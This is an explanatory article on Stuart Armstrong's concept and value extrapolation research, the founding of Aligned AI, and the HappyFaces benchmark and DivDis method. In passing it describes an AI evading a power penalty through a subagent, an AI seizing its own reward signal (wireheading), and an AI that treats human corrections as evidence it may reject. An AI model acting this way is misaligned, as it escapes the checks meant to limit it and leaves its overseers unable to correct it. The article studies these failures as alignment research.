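Rohin Shah accepted that a safe AI would contain some information about human values, but he thought this a weak conclusion because the language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal of it. An AI could do what a well-motivated assistant would do, which requires some knowledge of what people want but not answers to exotic philosophical cases. Another commenter imagined an assistant told to help as much as it can, to avoid anything its employer would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. That seemed far easier to build than an AI with a complete utility function.

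Armstrong replied that an AI able to judge which side effects are acceptable would already encode so much of human preferences that there would be little left to add. He also described a case in which doing nothing might not help. In it, an AI knows that its actions will put one of two designs for a more advanced AI into use, and that both will take the world into uncharted territory. Shah answered that the AI should tell people about the two possibilities and ask which they want. If their answer depends on how the AI phrases the question, he said, it should ask how they want to be asked, and if that also fails, it should pick at random or take an average.

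The first four premises are hard to dispute, and they make a good case against wholly value-free safety. The last two show less than Armstrong wanted. An AI has to recognise that a situation lies outside what people have judged, but it may not have to know what they would think of it, provided it can avoid the situation or ask them in time. The argument for necessity depends on whether a powerful AI could always do so, which is an open empirical question. *Concept Extrapolation*, the 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues, argues that training data will never be sufficient and that people can extrapolate concepts, and concludes that an aligned AI must be able to as well, but this doesn't settle the question.

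Armstrong's announcement also argued that concept extrapolation is necessary because other safety proposals share a weakness. Nate Soares quotes the passage in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). People can easily point to examples of AI behaviour with a low or high impact, but the definitions they draw from these examples fail in general. Attainable utility preservation, for example, uses a formula to penalise an AI for gaining too much power. Armstrong constructed a situation in which an AI evades the penalty through a subagent, a second agent acting for it. An AI that extended the concept of power, instead of applying the formula, would count the subagent's power too.

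This is a real argument for the usefulness of concept extrapolation, though it doesn't rule out a proposal that works without it.

*Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* gives a different reason for "almost sufficient", which is that value extrapolation lets an AI draw correct conclusions from imperfectly defined human data. In 2021 Armstrong had written that skill in handling model splintering, combined with some basic information about human values, felt to him almost enough to align even a very powerful AI. The claim depends heavily on how value extrapolation is defined, since an AI that extends every value *safely* to every new situation has already solved most of the problem. It also assumes that the AI will act on the values it has extended. Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this assumption. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working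 out how to aim an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at anything looked harder to him than working out where to aim it. If he is right, value extrapolation leaves the larger part of the problem unsolved.

### From stopped hearts to quantum fields

The definition of death is a fairly mild case. Franklin and colleagues point out that before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing several deaths each. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Once surgeons could restart a heart, people adopted a definition based on the brain, which would have to change again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

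An AI could probably have followed the first of these changes. Only a few features that used to occur together no longer did, and a patient who is up and about the day after an operation is plainly not dead, even if the old definition implies otherwise. People had cared about a stopped heart mainly because the person never came back, and that concern still applies during surgery.

Armstrong's extreme case is defining human beings in terms of quantum fields, the basic objects of modern particle physics. Philosophers have never found a definition of "human" that works in every circumstance. He proposes pointing to everyone now alive and telling the AI that these are humans, perhaps adding near misses such as apes, which are more like humans than ants are. The AI would then have to extend the concept to a model of the world whose basic objects don't include people.

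That involves two tasks. One is to find which arrangements of the fields correspond to the people in the examples. This might be extremely hard, but it has a right answer. Armstrong thought it would be easier than it looks. He argued to Filan that even an AI trained only on videos of happy people would find the hypothesis that there are actual people who are sometimes happy, provided it had a good model of the world. That hypothesis fits the videos far better than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved. The claim is plausible for present-day people and videos, which an AI could study in great detail.

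The other task is to decide about arrangements unlike any of the examples, and there may be no existing answer to find. Armstrong suggested that human rights have been relatively easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals still lived in large numbers, they might not care about some things that people value, and the concept of human rights would be harder to apply. He proposed either drawing the boundary generously or not creating such borderline beings. The second proposal keeps the world within the conditions in which the concept works, so the AI has less to extrapolate.

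### A toy formalism with numbers

Armstrong gave Filan a simplified account of his formalism for model splintering, using only features and probabilities. To compare two models, the AI translates the features of one into those of the other, carries the probability distribution across, and checks how well it matches the other model's distribution. If the match is perfect, the new model only adds detail; otherwise the old model contained errors, and a measure of distance can show how serious they are in typical environments.

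The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give a small worked case. Take one mole of gas, the chemist's standard amount, at a temperature of 300 kelvin. With standard values of $a$ and $b$ for nitrogen and carbon dioxide, the predicted pressures in atmospheres are:

| Volume of vessel | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals, nitrogen | Van der Waals, carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
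| 0.5 litres | 49 | 48 | 39 |

If both gases are equally likely, the old model predicts a pressure of 49 in the small vessel, and the new model predicts either 48 or 39, with equal probability. In the large vessel, the three predictions are within half a per cent of one another.

Now suppose that a controller learned to keep the pressure in large vessels below a limit, always calculating the pressure from the ideal gas law. Its goal might concern the calculated pressure or the actual pressure. The two hardly differ in training, but for half a litre of carbon dioxide, one is above a limit of 45 atmospheres and the other is below it. Comparing the distributions shows where the goal has become ambiguous, but not that the actual pressure is the one that matters, which follows from knowing that vessels burst.

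Armstrong's slides extended the series from the gas laws to bouncing atoms and then to quantum models. He told Filan that candidate reward functions could move back and forth between models in a similar way, with a penalty for complexity. He wasn't sure that the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. It is so general that it is easy to construct toy examples in which concept extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He had become confident through it that even the strangest change of world model could be written in one common form. He thought the difficulty of extending actual human values was much more a question for experiment.

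### Whether there is one right extension

Armstrong agreed with Filan that some concepts have a single natural successor and others have several. The concept of inertial mass had to change when physicists found that the speed of light is the same for every observer, but he saw only one real successor to it. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two. One is the physicist's definition, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and another is the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. Fire and air as the ancient Greeks understood them have no clear successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

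Armstrong had an explanation for why extrapolation works well in physics. If the world follows simple laws, and older concepts approximate them, then the extension of those concepts already existed and physicists only had to find it. Human values probably don't have this structure, and Armstrong denied that any true essence of human value lies behind people's scattered preferences. He concluded that no theory guarantees either that value extrapolation will work or that it will fail.

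His best evidence that it can work comes from history. The American founders declared it self-evident that all men are created equal, and he thought this led fairly directly to votes for women, although that result contradicts what the founders wrote and intended. Another example was legal equality, which turns some of people's many conflicting feelings about fairness into a fairly simple principle and leaves out the rest. Armstrong admitted that a society starting again from the same feelings might reach a different result.

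But someone has to judge whether these extensions were good, and people today judge them by values that came from those extensions. Some of the founders might have called votes for women a corruption of their principle. Armstrong raised this difficulty himself, remarking that people use their values to judge what counts as extrapolating well, and that this judgement then has to be extrapolated too.

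Armstrong's partial answer was that designers can build some of these judgements into the method. Programmers who treat list articles as likely clickbait are making a value judgement, perhaps without realising it, because "clickbait" means something that attracts attention in a way that isn't good for people. Armstrong hoped to do something similar for wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. The AI manipulates a small part of the world, the measurement, which is meant to represent a much larger part. He thought there was a 40% chance that some formula could identify this without much reference to values. If he found one, he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation and test whether the results improved.

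With this answer, the objection still holds but is less serious. People would still judge the results by their own values, but they could compare methods on cases they understand. They would still have to trust the method's results on cases they don't understand.

Filan wondered whether an AI would have to pick one extension when several remain. Armstrong preferred to mix them. Most people can't say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost none of their possible answers leads to a world without art or a world without people. Because people's preferences usually have diminishing returns, an AI can satisfy several fairly well at once. This argument is sound when the candidate extensions differ only in emphasis.

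### Extensions that reverse a value

Filan raised the case in which the candidate extensions are opposites. The Bitcoin blockchain keeps growing, so its length reaches a new value every day. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. That preference could be extended to wanting a high balance forever, or to wanting a low one once the blockchain passes a certain length. Both extensions fit all the evidence so far, but once the blockchain passes that length, they share no preference that a mix of the two could preserve.

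Armstrong accepted that splintering in this broad sense happens constantly and that the set of possible extensions is huge. He also accepted that mixing fails for opposed values. An AI can satisfy wishes for both human flourishing and paperclips, but not for both human flourishing and extreme suffering. But he argued that there is no evidence for a reversal. If the person had planned to withdraw the money on that date, their words or actions would show signs of it. Without such signs, he argued, an AI should disregard the reversal, as scientists disregard the theory that emeralds will turn blue next year.

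Filan asked what in the AI's design would make it do so. Armstrong first suggested that odd extensions cancel out, since for every one in which a value suddenly drops, it rises in another. If someone has valued a thing at $X$, and the candidates for tomorrow are $0$, $X$ and $2X$ with equal weights, the average is $X$ and nothing changes. But if the candidates are $X$ and $-X$, the average is zero and the AI stops caring about the thing, as Filan pointed out. Cancellation preserves the old value only if the candidates are spread evenly around it, which amounts to assuming in advance that the old value is the most likely.

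Armstrong came to compare the difficulty with the problem of induction, the question of why the past is any guide to the future. Scientists deal with that problem by starting from some view of which theories are likely, and he named three sources for a similar view of which values are likely. A value that reverses is more complex than one that doesn't, though he didn't want to rely on complexity. People's other values don't reverse for no reason, and people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to do so.

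Armstrong recalled that his earlier work with Mindermann ruled out deriving values from observation alone, so designers would have to assume some connection between what people say and what they value. Given that assumption, his reply is a proper argument, and it leaves an AI no worse off with blockchains than a scientist is with emeralds. It helps less when a new feature matters, as in Filan's example of everyone's consciousness being switched off. An AI would need to know that this differs from a longer blockchain. Armstrong granted that the two are easy to tell apart only because people apply human judgement.

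### Where the candidates come from

Armstrong told Filan that he worried more about whether the right extension would be among the candidates than about choosing between them, which many people assumed was the hard part of the plan. If an AI hesitates between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved. Ordinary machine learning produces only one candidate. Ensemble methods, which train several models and combine them, produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but someone has to specify these beforehand, which Armstrong considered a bit of a cheat.

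The company's first experiments had given him an idea of where useful candidates might come from. For example, a set of images might show either a handwritten zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so a classifier could use hundreds of features. If the AI also has unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary independently. If the left and right halves of the digits vary independently instead, it should consider different features.

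This answers the worry that there are far too many candidates, but only partly answers the worry that the right one might be missing, because the unlabelled images reveal only the separations between features that occur in them. An AI about to create a new kind of situation would have to use its model of the world to predict which features its action will separate.

Filan also asked whether progress with pictures of happy faces would help anyone extrapolate legal equality, or whether each concept would need new ideas. Armstrong had earlier placed all the cases on one continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of world model. He now said that one method might work for all of them, but that this was a practical question. His evidence in favour was the lesson about unlabelled data and the fact that standard training methods had been enough for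 the image task, which he hadn't been sure of beforehand. Both are reasons to continue the work, but neither is much evidence about legal equality, because nobody has a collection of examples of it with the features neatly varied.

### Correction as evidence

Corrigibility is an AI's acceptance of correction, including changes to its goals. Filan asked how it related to concept extrapolation, and Armstrong answered that they were both closely related and quite different. Corrigibility is itself a concept that needs extending. People have examples of well-intentioned human assistants and want to know what the equivalent would be in an AI much more capable than people. A good method of concept extrapolation could help them work that out.

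The difference lies in what happens when someone corrects the AI. Armstrong thought most work on corrigibility, including some of his own, involves replacing the AI's utility function. An agent whose goals can change in this way may behave inconsistently, for example by working against its own future self. He wanted an AI with a settled process for extending its values. In retrospect, its behaviour would look like that of a Bayesian agent, which revises its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives. Human feedback would be part of the evidence, and would count as reliable exactly when it pointed towards people's real values.

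This may be more consistent, but it makes the AI's acceptance of correction conditional. An AI that treats a correction as evidence can conclude that the evidence is bad. If its process for extending values is sound, it will reject only mistaken corrections, but if the process is flawed, it may dismiss the feedback that would have exposed the flaw. Armstrong warned against giving an AI this way of thinking from the beginning. He wanted the AI only to behave in a way compatible with that thinking, but he didn't explain what would make an AI with a flawed process defer in the meantime.

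### Whether small successes carry over to powerful AI

Soares published an exchange on this question between himself, his colleague Rob Bensinger, Armstrong and Gorman. Bensinger expected little overlap between what makes an image classifier more cautious and what makes an AGI safe. He compared the two problems to building a safe elevator and a safe bridge. He also feared that calling such classifiers "aligned" would give the field a false sense of progress. Soares was mainly concerned with what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

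Gorman agreed that aligning an AGI was more than a larger version of making narrow systems robust. But she argued that because nobody knows when or where a superintelligence will arise, researchers need to scale the problem down to something they can study now. This is an argument for starting early, whether or not the results carry over. She said that some of the methods might generalise, and called this "a hopeful statement".

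Armstrong described the aim as making an AI's reward function update at the same time as its world model, so that any gain in capability would also bring a change in alignment. If that worked, it would address Soares's concern directly. The image experiments covered only the first part, in which an algorithm finds that several features could explain its labels and forms a candidate from each. Armstrong said that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, perhaps temporarily, run their course, and that the next insights would have to come from practical experiments.

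Soares thought that getting an AI to ask about ambiguous data was worth doing, and that it would be embarrassing not to try it, but he couldn't see how it would help anyone aim an AGI at a chosen concept. He was more receptive to the broader idea of model splintering, and said that work on it might be among the few approaches that could help with the core problem if they succeeded far better than he expected.

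Filan suggested to Armstrong that an AGI might raise new problems that the image case doesn't contain. Armstrong replied that he had started with the advanced problem, rather than planning to build up to alignment from image classification. He was using images as the simplest non-trivial version of that problem to develop a theory, just as physicists had learned a great deal from toy examples. He said people would trust a method with an AGI because this work had led to a theory solid enough to cover both cases, not because the method had worked on images. This approach would avoid a crude extrapolation from images to AGI, but it depended on a theory he didn't yet have.

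## The founding of Aligned AI and its case for a company, 2021 to 2022

Armstrong and Gorman founded their own company to look for that theory. They had met when she was living in San Francisco and he was giving a talk on inferring what people want from their behaviour alone, a subject he had studied with Mindermann. Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, a short profile for *Fortune*, quotes Gorman as saying the meeting led to "extensive research collaboration" and eventually to the company. By September 2021 they had written a paper together.

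Armstrong left the Future of Humanity Institute for Aligned AI. He had begun to feel that the alignment problem could be solved, and he and Gorman thought that a solution would do little good unless someone got it to the people building AI. An academic institute is a reasonable place to work on a solution but has few ways of getting it to them.

### A private company that called itself a benefit corporation

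Aligned AI was incorporated as a private limited company on 13 December 2021, according to *ALIGNED AI LIMITED*, its Companies House entry in the British register. The entry lists its business as software publishing and software development. Armstrong announced the company publicly on 17 February 2022, and the founders answered questions from 1 to 4 March on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

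EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, a short reference page, calls the company a "benefit corporation". London Futurists (2022) quoted the same description from the company's website when advertising a talk by Armstrong that May. In most US states, a benefit corporation is a legal form of company whose directors must weigh a public benefit against shareholders' interests. British law has no form of that name. The nearest equivalent is the community interest company, which must include those words or "CIC" in its name, so Aligned AI Limited wasn't one. An ordinary British company can write a social purpose into its articles of association, the rules it is run by, and its directors must then pursue that purpose. But shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can usually change the articles. The label therefore expressed an intention, and any legal force it had depended on the articles and on who held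 the shares.

A reader of the announcement asked whether the company was a British or American public-benefit corporation, who the other founders were, and how much money they had. Armstrong replied that it was "UK based currently" and that Gorman was the other co-founder. He didn't say how much money they had. On its website, the company said only that it would use "the funds raised" to hire researchers, programmers and software engineers.

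The early team was small. Armstrong was chief research officer, and he named only Gorman and Oliver Daniels-Koch as others likely to answer questions in March. The company was looking for a principal machine learning engineer and other senior staff. Armstrong wanted technically skilled people who shared the company's values and could move quickly from a theory to a model, test it, and go back to the theory.

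### From small problems to powerful AI

The case for a company started from a recurring conversation between the founders while they were still doing research together. Gorman would ask how alignment methods were going to get into the AIs people were building. Armstrong would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build them in. "But what about everybody else?" Gorman would reply. She called Aligned AI their answer to that question. She also hoped a company could attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and give part of their salaries to charity.

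They planned to start with research on value extrapolation, which they thought mainstream machine learning and AI safety researchers had both neglected. Armstrong listed several established fields that overlap with it, including the detection of unfamiliar inputs and transfer learning (reusing on one task what a system learned on another), but said he and Gorman had to come up with most of the key concepts themselves.

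The founders planned to turn successful research into products if they believed they could sell them responsibly, which they took to mean without advancing AI's capabilities more than its safety. The launch post called this "alignment as a service" for limited AIs. It argued that value extrapolation "scales down as well as up", because ordinary companies also want algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations and that become cautious and ask for guidance when their instructions are ambiguous. Under this plan, sales would spread the methods across the whole industry before anyone developed AGI.

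The last step is the hardest to follow. In March the founders said their goal was to get solutions to the "actors developing powerful transformative artificial intelligence". Those actors are a handful of companies, which Armstrong had expected to adopt good alignment research anyway. A small firm's likely customers are Gorman's "everybody else", such as the retail chain with the security cameras. Selling to retailers would help with the risk from powerful AI if one of them, or one of their suppliers, went on to build such a system, or if the product became so standard that the leading developers adopted it too. Both are possible, but the founders didn't say which they were counting on.

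One questioner asked whether solving 10% of the problem would bring none of the reward, 10% of it, or 20%. Armstrong thought it would bring more than 10%, because progress on value extrapolation would make most other safety methods easier, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. He said progress on those methods would also help value extrapolation. His estimate is plausible for research, but partial success at selling could have quite different results. If a thousand retailers used a method but no leading AI developer did, the founders' main worry would remain largely unaddressed.

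When asked what could make the work fail, Armstrong said that a fast increase in AI capabilities might produce a superintelligence before the company was ready. He added that the work might get harder if the best algorithms became less interpretable than they were in 2022.

### Doubts about what was new

Many of the comments on the launch post were friendly. The sharpest complaint came from a reader who knew Armstrong's work well and had downvoted the post. He would have been glad to hear that Armstrong had some good ideas and a reason to develop them in a business. But he objected that the post suggested Armstrong now knew how to build aligned AI, using an idea that people had been arguing over for years, without explaining what was different this time.

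Armstrong gave two reasons for his new confidence. First, the problem felt central to alignment in a way that other approaches hadn't, so progress on it would be progress in general, and a single error wouldn't make all the work useless. Second, he and Gorman had generated some key concepts, which suggested that the problem was ripe for progress. The first is a reason to work on value extrapolation, but it would have been just as good a reason several years earlier. The second does describe a change, though he pointed to concepts rather than a result that a sceptic could check. The complaint seems fair as a criticism of the post, but it doesn't show that the idea was wrong.

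Another reader asked how anyone would know the problem had been solved. Armstrong first answered that they would have to understand the insides of the algorithm and prove theorems about it, because watching its behaviour wouldn't be enough. When the reader pressed him on what the insides should look like, he compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know it had solved the moon landing. NASA could have pointed to solved sub-problems, such as separating and reconnecting the modules, and to a lander that ought to work under the laws of physics.

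For value extrapolation, he said, the equivalent would be a mix of practical and theoretical evidence:

- The method works wherever people can test it completely. His example was an AI that successfully runs a school from a list of human moral principles.
- It works on the testable parts of more complicated situations.
- There are models of how it behaves in extreme situations, with strong theoretical arguments that the models are correct.
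- Researchers understand the theory much better and are confident in it.
- Determined attempts to break the method fail.
- Interpretability tools find what the designers expected to find inside the AI.

The reader replied that the field was already aiming for most of these. Only the two theoretical conditions looked new to him, and he suspected that meeting them would be about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel. The moon analogy is also weakest on the theoretical conditions. NASA's engineers could rely on physical laws that hold on the Moon as they do on Earth, whereas Armstrong acknowledged to Filan that no theory guarantees that value extrapolation will work.

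The launch post had cited people's skill at extending values as encouragement. One commenter thought the evidence for that skill was narrow, because it came from people who live among many others like themselves, benefit from cooperation, and usually lose power before doing great harm if they go badly wrong. The commenter added that nobody knows how well people would do without those constraints, and that an AGI might not be subject to them. Armstrong answered that he didn't put much weight on the point except as something to investigate, including whether designers could reproduce the social conditions.

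Others asked whose way of extending values the company would use, given how much people differ. Armstrong said it would look for a solution acceptable to one given person and generalise from there. A commenter called this fragile because of several impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. Armstrong replied that scaling people's utilities and adding them up was much more feasible in practice than the theory suggested. He also pointed out that some uses, such as defining an AI that has little impact on the world, don't require combining anyone's values. Neither of them mentioned that the problem was easier for the early products, since a shop that buys a theft detector decides what counts as theft and is the only customer to satisfy.

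### Whether anyone would pay

Aligned AI had little to sell when it launched. When a reader asked which AIs the company could already align, roughly what it would charge, and whether it could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, Armstrong told him to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. In March, Gorman said that the company was starting with research and would build its product on the results.

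She wanted the product to resemble computer-aided design software, which engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers even where no regulation requires it, because they want their structures to stay up. She thought companies would want alignment tools for a similar reason, since an AI that goes wrong costs them money in public relations and legal settlements. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* predicts more generally that reliable and aligned systems will ultimately be most in demand.

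The bet is reasonable for reliability that customers can see. Better generalisation is harder to sell, because its benefit appears in situations the customer hasn't met yet. A theft detector that has learned the wrong feature may pass every test on last year's recordings. If it fails later, the shop can label some of the new footage and retrain it. The best customers would therefore be those for whom new labels are expensive or even one failure is very damaging.

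A commenter on the launch post said that companies don't like to share their algorithms with many outside firms, so a firm offering only alignment would have to persuade them to let in one more. He suggested hiring very persuasive people and selling a wider package of "trustworthy AI services" that also covered bias and privacy, which companies were already paying for. Another commenter proposed a partnership with an established provider of such services. The founders thanked them and said they would think about the ideas.

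Gorman told Lev-Ram in August 2023 that the company had more inquiries from possible customers than it could service, but a great many businesses were asking about AI then, so the inquiries are weak evidence for the premise. It would be much stronger evidence if customers had compared the method with labelling more data, kept paying for it, and seen fewer failures in conditions that neither side had prepared for. The business might do well even if the premise failed, if customers mostly bought something else from the company, such as general advice.

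### What revenue might do to the research

One of the friendlier commenters guessed that the method would involve training several models on the same data, treating disagreement between them as a sign that a situation was unfamiliar, and perhaps asking a person for help. He thought this was promising and well worth developing, but was slightly worried that the immediate problems of deployment would distract the company from problems specific to AGI.

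The worry is reasonable. A customer with an image classifier needs the system to notice an ambiguity and ask about it, but the later parts of Armstrong's plan, in which an AI extends abstract values to situations that no person can judge, have no obvious buyer. A company that depends on revenue will be tempted to postpone that work, and can do so for years without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Earning revenue could also speed up AI development. The founders meant to hold back methods that would advance capabilities more than safety, but customers would want a classifier that copes with new situations because it is a better classifier. In 2022 the founders relied on their own judgement to decide what to sell. Armstrong (2026) later conceded in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that a project of this kind will increase AI capabilities. An AI that has to work out how the concept of "smiling"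 should extend to new situations must learn a great deal about how the world works, and that knowledge is useful for almost any goal.

He concluded that this made the case for a company stronger. If the research turns out to be dangerous, nobody should publish it, so a university would lose its main advantage, which is openness. A company can keep its methods private or patent them, and license them on conditions to a developer it trusts. This position is a considerable change from 2022, when Aligned AI promised on its website that the results of the research would be available to companies building AI. He also assumed that a company under commercial pressure would keep the right things secret.

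Armstrong didn't think it could be relied on to do so without safeguards. He proposed that an independent ethics board should own the intellectual property and have the power to block its use, but admitted that this solved the problem only formally. The harder case is a board that seems fussy and overcautious, and whose decisions cost people income they feel they have earned. A plain choice between a little more profit and a catastrophe is unlikely. He didn't expect to be immune to that pressure himself. He also concluded from OpenAI's history that a board has little power if the staff can leave and continue the same work at a partner organisation. So he suggested letting the board remove the dangerous methods and turn the company towards making quick profits from ideas it had discarded, which would give investors and staff less reason to resist.

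That last proposal would make it easier to stop dangerous work, but it would also end the long-term research the company was supposed to invest in. What a company works on should show whether revenue has gradually had the same effect. The worry would be weaker if the company kept researching parts of the plan that no customer needs, or if the founders declined to sell a profitable method, and stronger if the work narrowed over time to what current customers asked for.

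## Learning several readings of the same labelled images, 2022

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, an image benchmark for comparing algorithms. An algorithm receives labelled images that fit two different tasks equally well, and it has to learn both. The benchmark isolates the part of the plan that worried Armstrong most, getting an AI to come up with the right candidates at all.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

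Every image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the company's announcement, describes three sets:

- In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every non-smiling face has "SAD".
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word.
- The validation set, which researchers use to check their results, contains the four combinations in equal numbers.

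The company also kept back a test set of similar composition.

A classifier trained on the labelled set could classify images by the facial expression or by the word, just as a classifier of huskies and lions could use the animal or the background. Aligned AI expected an ordinary network to use the word, because the word stands out more than the expression. The developer could have intended either reading, so the algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. It may train on the unlabelled images, but it has no information about which combination each one shows.

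A person is needed only after training. The developer sees a smiling face marked "SAD" and says how to classify it, which determines which of the two classifiers is used for all future images. Aligned AI contrasted this with a system that asks for a label when it notices an unfamiliar image. That system learns the label for that one image, but not what its task was.

Aligned AI called the images in which face and word conflict "cross type" images, and called their share of a dataset the mix rate. It is better for an algorithm to need fewer of these images, because an AI in use may meet very few such cases before it has to act. The company's eventual aim was a method that needs only one cross type image, or even just one that the AI has predicted rather than seen. Its two measures of success were the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right, and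 the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Using its own unpublished method, "extrapolate", the company reported a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. It also tuned one variant of the method for low mix rates. An algorithm can reach 0.75 without separating the features, so the scores are less impressive than they look. For example, two classifiers that both read the word would get every word and half of the expressions right, which averages 0.75. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

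For comparison, Aligned AI ran DivDis, a method Stanford University researchers had published that year. The company noted that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50%, well outside the range used for scoring. There is a good reason to care about low mix rates, but Aligned AI designed the benchmark, chose the range and ran the comparison itself. Outsiders couldn't repeat the result because they didn't have the company's own method.

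Readers raised several objections. One thought the task had little to do with unfamiliar situations and was closer to clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups. The algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled ones to recognise the two familiar groups, and then build one classifier for each way of dividing the other two between "happy" and "sad". The reader admitted that this simple version wouldn't win, because the first step ignores the labels. It would also depend on face and word being the most prominent differences between the images, when faces also differ in hair, age and lighting. Still, the objection shows how much information the benchmark provides, since the algorithm is given examples of every combination it will face and the number of features to find.

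Another reader asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. The answer was that this would be cheating, since it uses the contestant's own knowledge of the features. The reader who had suggested clustering then said that a customer would want that knowledge built into a safety product. Aligned AI replied that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of automatic monitoring. Engineers who know the domain would train and watch the main system, and the algorithm would help them when its features splintered unexpectedly.

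### Faces with coloured bars

When Aligned AI announced its results on the game CoinRun in 2023, it added a demonstration with a stronger simplicity bias. The labelled images showed smiling faces above a red bar and frowning faces above a blue one. A network can tell red from blue with almost no processing, but it must learn a good deal about faces to recognise a smile. The company stated that its algorithm still separated facial expression from colour.

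The account of the demonstration described which features coincided and the outcome, but not the accuracy, the number of images or the mix rate. One commenter found the claim impressive but wondered how it could work without a lot of earlier training or specialised knowledge, and how anyone could tell that the algorithm was really choosing between those two features. An accuracy figure for frowning faces above red bars would have largely answered the second question. Without these details, the demonstration is an interesting report of success but not a test.

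The company also withheld its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes as proprietary. The paper discloses that ACE uses unlabelled data and diversification, which means training several predictors that agree on the labelled data but rely on different features. It cites DivDis and an earlier method by Damien Teney and colleagues as related work. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to publish a training method under the name ACE.

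A network can learn two readings of the same labels with any of the three published methods, but the company may have used a different algorithm to obtain its 2022 and 2023 results.

### How DivDis trains disagreeing heads

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from a network that has one shared part and several small output parts, called heads. The shared part turns an image into a list of features, and each head turns those features into an answer of its own. Training adjusts the whole network to make a sum of three terms as small as possible:

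$$\sum_i A(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i B(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is head number $i$, and the developer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

The term $A$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers on labelled images. It applies to every head, so no head can differ from the others by ignoring the labels. With this term alone, simplicity bias would lead all the heads to learn the same easy feature.

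The term $I$ pushes them apart. It is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of images to which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$, then

$$I(f_1, f_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The result is measured in bits. If two heads always give the same answer, and that answer is "happy" half the time, they share one bit. Two statistically independent heads share none. Rewarding disagreement would be easier, but Lee and colleagues point out that one head could then give the opposite of another's answer on every unlabelled image. Both heads would be relying on the same feature, and they would still share one bit because each head's answer can be worked out from the other's.

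Minimising mutual information alone would allow a head to classify every unlabelled image as "happy", because a head with constant output shares no information with any other head. The optional term $B$ prevents this by penalising a head whose overall proportions of predictions differ from a chosen target, such as the proportions in the labelled data.

Training leaves the developer with several heads and no indication of which one is right. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose:

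- A person labels the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right.
- A person labels a random sample instead, which takes more labels because the heads agree on many of the images.
- A person looks at maps of the image regions that influence each head, which can work even on a training image to which all the heads give the same answer.

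The researchers tested DivDis on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. On pictures with other combinations, standard methods did no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. A single well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head.

A more natural test used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. One reader of the HappyFaces announcement had suggested filtering an existing collection, Waterbirds, until bird and background always matched. Lee and colleagues did this for their labelled set and called the result Waterbirds-CC. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two models trained independently reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised that only to 36.0%. Choosing helped little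 because both models made the same mistake, so the gain from DivDis came mainly from training the heads to differ.

The method did less well on the original version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and sex usually, but not always, go together. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it on data that identified the groups, but 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

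### Why rare conflicts count against the right answer

HappyFaces is a convenient example for seeing what the mutual-information term does. Suppose that half the unlabelled images say "HAPPY", half the faces smile, and the two kinds of conflict are equally common. One head reads the word perfectly and the other reads the face perfectly, so they disagree exactly on the cross-type images. If these make up a share $r$ of the set, the two heads share

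$$1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r) \ \text{bits}$$

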